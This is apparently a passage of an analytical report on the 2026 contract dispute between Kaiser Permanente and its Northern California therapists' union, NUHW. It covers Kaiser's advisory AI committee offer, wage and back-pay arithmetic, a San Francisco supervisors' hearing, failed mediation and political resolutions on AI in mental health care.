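At the 34th session, on June 4, Kaiser offered the therapists an advisory AI committee, and NUHW rejected it. A week later, Kaiser told the therapists that the union had rejected the offer "without engaging on its substance" and had brought no proposals of its own.

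NUHW did discuss the substance in its bulletin about the session, including how seldom the committee would meet and how little power it would have. But the union refused to negotiate these details until Kaiser accepted the southern clause, so Kaiser had some reason to complain.

The union's refusal made tactical sense. Kaiser was already describing the committee as a proposal "addressing concerns about artificial intelligence". If NUHW had accepted the committee first, Kaiser could have told the public that it had dealt with AI, and the union would have been less likely to get the clause. The drawback was that therapists didn't find out how much Kaiser would improve the offer.

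Kaiser doesn't appear to have proposed such a committee before the strike, and may have done so afterward because of the publicity. It could also use its AI agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, finished that spring, as a template.

The two sides agreed on June 4 to try mediation. A mediator carries proposals between the parties and suggests compromises but can't impose a contract.

### Kaiser's wage offer

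By June, Kaiser was offering raises totaling 17.5 percent over four years. That was half a percentage point more than the 17 percent it had offered 10 months earlier, on August 12, 2025 (Kaiser Permanente, 2025).

Other Kaiser workers had accepted larger raises. *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026) announced in April that members of the Alliance's unions had approved 52 contracts with raises of 21.5 percent. Professional staff at Kaiser in one Alliance union, UFCW Local 400, approved their contract by 974 votes to 39, and the union published the dates of each raise (UFCW Local 400, 2026). NUHW members in Southern California had received 20 percent in 2025.

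| | Offer to Northern California therapists | UFCW Local 400 | NUHW in Southern California |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raise | 5% on ratification | 6.5% in March 2026 | 5.5% |
| Second | 4.5% in October 2026 | 6.5% in October 2026 | 5.5% |
| Third | 4% in October 2027 | 3% in August and 2.5% in October 2027 | 5% |
| Fourth | 4% in October 2028 | 3% in October 2028 | 4% |
| Simple total | 17.5% | 21.5% | 20% |
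| Compounded total | 18.7% | 23.3% | 21.5% |

The compounded totals are higher because each raise applies to pay already increased by earlier raises. For the northern therapists, the four raises compound to about 18.7 percent (1.05 × 1.045 × 1.04 × 1.04 ≈ 1.187). An Alliance member with the same starting salary as a therapist would earn nearly 4 percent more by late 2028. The Alliance member would also get more of the increase early, with pay up 13.4 percent by October 2026 compared with 9.7 percent under the offer to the therapists.

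The southern therapists also got a $2,500 bonus, but they started from lower pay than their northern colleagues.

Holmes and Peasnall justified the Alliance's raises partly by citing pandemic-related inflation during its members' previous contracts. Northern California therapists experienced that inflation too, but Kaiser may think it already pays them enough, since it aims to pay staff on average up to 10 percent above the local market.

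Kaiser also held its offer to the Alliance at 21.5 percent through two strikes, from early October 2025 until the unions accepted it. The therapists could reasonably have concluded that a short strike wouldn't get them a bigger raise.

Kaiser told the therapists that a full-time clinician with a master's degree and seven years of experience "could earn about $36,000 more per year by October 2028". That figure includes step increases, which therapists get under the existing pay scale as they gain experience. Kaiser's figures for lost back pay imply that this clinician earns about $137,000 now, so the new raises would add roughly $26,000 and the steps about $10,000.

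### Back pay and the quarrel over dates

Kaiser refused to make the raises retroactive to September 30, 2025, when the old contract expired. In August, Kaiser said the same clinician could have received up to $5,900 more if the union had accepted one of Kaiser's earlier proposals. This is about $570 for each month without a contract.

The loss would have grown faster from October 2026, when the second raise was due. If the two sides had settled on Kaiser's terms at the end of that month, this clinician would have been about $8,000 worse off than with an agreement a year earlier.

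In 2022, Kaiser had offered the therapists up to $6,300 in back pay to call off a strike. Now it was refusing back pay to its other unions as well. OFNHP, an Alliance union, told its members in *Kaiser Bargaining Update Proposal Submitted and What Comes Next* that Kaiser had always made their raises retroactive before but was now refusing both back pay and a ratification bonus. The union argued that the refusal "isn't about money – it's about power".

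The arithmetic fits that explanation. Even if all 2,400 therapists earned as much as the clinician in Kaiser's example, the refusal would save Kaiser only about $1.4 million a month, compared with an average monthly net income of $775 million in 2025. Kaiser gains much more from the refusal by making it expensive for the therapists to wait.

Clinicians could still gain financially from waiting if it led to a much better raise. With the Alliance's raises, Kaiser's example clinician would earn about $5,000 a year more from October 2026 than under Kaiser's offer, and would make up the $5,900 in a little over a year. But the union also had to weigh layoffs and workload, which are harder to value in dollars.

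The two sides then argued over when to start mediation. On July 1, Sims and Smith (2026) told therapists in *An update on contract negotiations* that Kaiser was ready to begin as soon as possible and that NUHW's leaders were "stalling". Kaiser said the union had refused every date before August.

NUHW doesn't appear to have explained the delay publicly. Its negotiators may have been unavailable, but the union also had a complaint to regulators about the E-visit and a hearing before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors planned for July, and it would have been in a stronger position after both. The clinician in Kaiser's example lost about $800 over the six weeks between Kaiser's message and the start of mediation, though Kaiser could have made up that loss by agreeing to back pay.

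### The San Francisco hearing

Supervisor Chyanne Chen called the hearing after constituents, including Kaiser employees, complained to her about Kaiser's approach. The hearing took place at City Hall on July 21, the day after NUHW sent its complaint to regulators. San Francisco had a financial interest in the subject because it buys Kaiser coverage for its employees and retirees.

The union organized its case around three contract proposals it called the "Terrible Three". According to NUHW's *San Francisco Supervisors Show Support for Kaiser Therapists at Special Hearing* (2026), these concerned AI, layoffs and outsourcing, and Kaiser's sole discretion over how it organizes care. Three Kaiser therapists each covered one subject and answered questions.

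Molly Parsons praised Kaiser's integrated health care as "an excellent model" and asked why Kaiser wanted to separate mental health care from it. She said Kaiser "clearly wants to radically downsize" its mental health workforce and rely more on apps and outside companies. The claim about apps and outside companies has more support than the claim about downsizing. Kaiser has greatly expanded its outside network, but it says its licensed mental health staff in Northern California also grew, from 2,887 to 2,990 in the year to March 2025. Telephone representatives had begun taking over triage by then. The staff increase is evidence against downsizing so far, but it can't show what Kaiser would do with the powers it was requesting.

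Tianna Lui, a therapist in San Francisco, said some of her LGBTQ+ patients had told her they had "waited forever" to find a clinician with her background. An online questionnaire that scores symptoms and offers one outside service doesn't help patients find such a clinician. They can phone and ask for a particular kind of therapist, but a short phone script may not help much either. Kaiser could fix this by letting patients state a preference in the E-visit and matching them accordingly, without bringing back the old triage system.

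Ilana Marcucci-Morris told the supervisors that she had seen AI make errors in patient care at work, KQED reported. KQED did not specify the errors or name the software.

Two experts from outside Kaiser also spoke. NUHW's *Tuesday SF Supervisors to Hold Kaiser Mental Health Hearing* (2026) identifies one as Jasmine Smith, associate executive director of the California chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. Smith accepted that AI could help with administrative work but said that technology which "may reinforce existing disparities" should not influence how quickly people get care. Her concern is reasonable for any tool trained on past decisions, but nobody has published evidence that Kaiser's screening treats some groups worse.

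The other expert, Linda Michaels of the Psychotherapy Action Network, argued that replacing therapists might save Kaiser money at first but would be "a very costly long-term gambit". Kaiser has to pay for its members' later illnesses, so bad mental health care could cost it more in the end. But Michaels gave no estimate in the passages NUHW published, and Kaiser doesn't pay for the later care of members who leave.

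### Kaiser's letter to the supervisors

Kaiser's executives declined to attend. Chen said she was "shocked", and Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, said their absence suggested the therapists' account was "pretty accurate".

Kaiser did not take part in the hearing. It had ordinary reasons not to argue about a contract in front of politicians three weeks before mediation, but its absence meant that nobody there could question the therapists' claims or supply data on how patients fare after screening.

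Kaiser had told the board in a July 16 letter that AI did not make clinical decisions, replace licensed clinicians or "provide therapy instead of therapists", according to *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* in Becker's Behavioral Health. This was clearer than some of Kaiser's earlier statements because Kaiser specifically ruled out AI therapy.

Kaiser's letter told the city that AI didn't replace clinicians, which was close to what the therapists wanted in their contract. But the letter described only current practice, which Kaiser could change the next month without contradicting the letter. A contract clause would last for years, and the union could ask an arbitrator to enforce it. Kaiser still wouldn't agree to say in the contract that it didn't intend to replace clinicians with AI.

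### Four days of mediation

The two sides met with a mediator from August 11 to 14. Just before the talks, Kaiser repeated its wage offer and said the AI committee was "still on the table". It also cited the MIT researchers who had called its agreement with the Alliance a landmark, and said it had offered NUHW "a similar framework".

The comparison favors Kaiser, since the Alliance's members also have their older protection against layoffs. In June, Kaiser said the therapists' committee would "provide input and recommendations". In August, it said the committee would let clinicians and union representatives "help inform recommendations", which sounds slightly weaker. Both messages were summaries, so the proposal may not have changed.

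Kaiser and NUHW made no progress in four days of mediation and set no further dates, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026). Kaiser doesn't seem to have published its own account of why the mediation failed.

Mediation had helped end the therapists' strikes in 2022, after ten weeks, and in 2025, after more than six months. Those strikes had left Kaiser without many of its therapists, but in August 2026 the therapists were at work and Kaiser was losing little by waiting. By September 1 the therapists had authorized a three-day strike but had not set a date.

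### The two resolutions

The union had more success with politicians. In August the California Democratic Party adopted a resolution, which NUHW published in full. The resolution states that AI in mental health care must support "rather than replace the clinical judgment of licensed clinicians" and calls for informed consent, transparent algorithms and human oversight of clinical decisions.

The preamble names Kaiser as one of the providers using AI for screening, triage, notes and care recommendations. But the resolution doesn't mention the contract talks or include any requests to Kaiser. Kaiser already says that AI doesn't make clinical decisions, so it could probably agree with the resolution's main principle. Kaiser and the union disagree about whether an E-visit recommendation is a clinical decision and whether Kaiser should put the principle in a contract.

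San Francisco's resolution was more specific, urging Kaiser to "withdraw its 'Terrible Three' contract demands" and to bargain in good faith. The board's 11 members adopted it unanimously on September 1, while Kaiser's nurses were picketing over their own contract. NUHW said San Francisco was the first city to pass such a resolution.

The supervisors adopted the union's nickname for the proposals and much of its description of them. According to Becker, one of the supervisors' objections was that Kaiser had rejected language requiring that new technology support staff therapists, not replace them. The southern clause is weaker than that language because it only states an intention. The resolution is therefore good evidence that the union persuaded the supervisors, but it adds little evidence about what Kaiser is doing.

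Some of the coverage was misleading. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) reported that one of the proposals would let Kaiser refer more patients to "AI-based therapy platforms". The proposal was about outside contractors in general, and there is little evidence that those companies treat Kaiser's patients with AI. Becker's reported that Kaiser "said" it was using AI to record therapy sessions and screen patients. The part about screening would have been an important admission if Kaiser had made it, but the sentence closely resembles one in NUHW's press release, which attributes the screening to "algorithms". Becker's probably attributed the union's words to Kaiser and changed "algorithms" to AI.

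San Francisco can't set the terms of a private employer's union contract. Its influence comes from the $508 million in premiums that it and other local public employers paid Kaiser in 2025, but the quoted demands include no threat to move that business elsewhere. Kaiser responded that it disagreed with the union's description of its mental health care and wanted a fair agreement, but it announced no change to its proposals.

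### The last known positions and the new contract

On September 2, KALW reported that the two sides still had no deal and had not scheduled their next session. NUHW still wanted the southern clause on AI, and Kaiser's last announced offer was the advisory committee without that clause.

Kaiser and the therapists settled in the fall of 2026. The therapists had ratified a new four-year contract by November, according to NUHW's news page. It is unclear what ended the deadlock or whether a mediator was involved.

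The contract's terms on AI are also unclear. It may include the southern clause, Kaiser's committee or a combination of the two. The union may have given up the clause in exchange for better terms on layoffs, scheduling or pay, so ratification alone doesn't show that the therapists got the protection they asked for.
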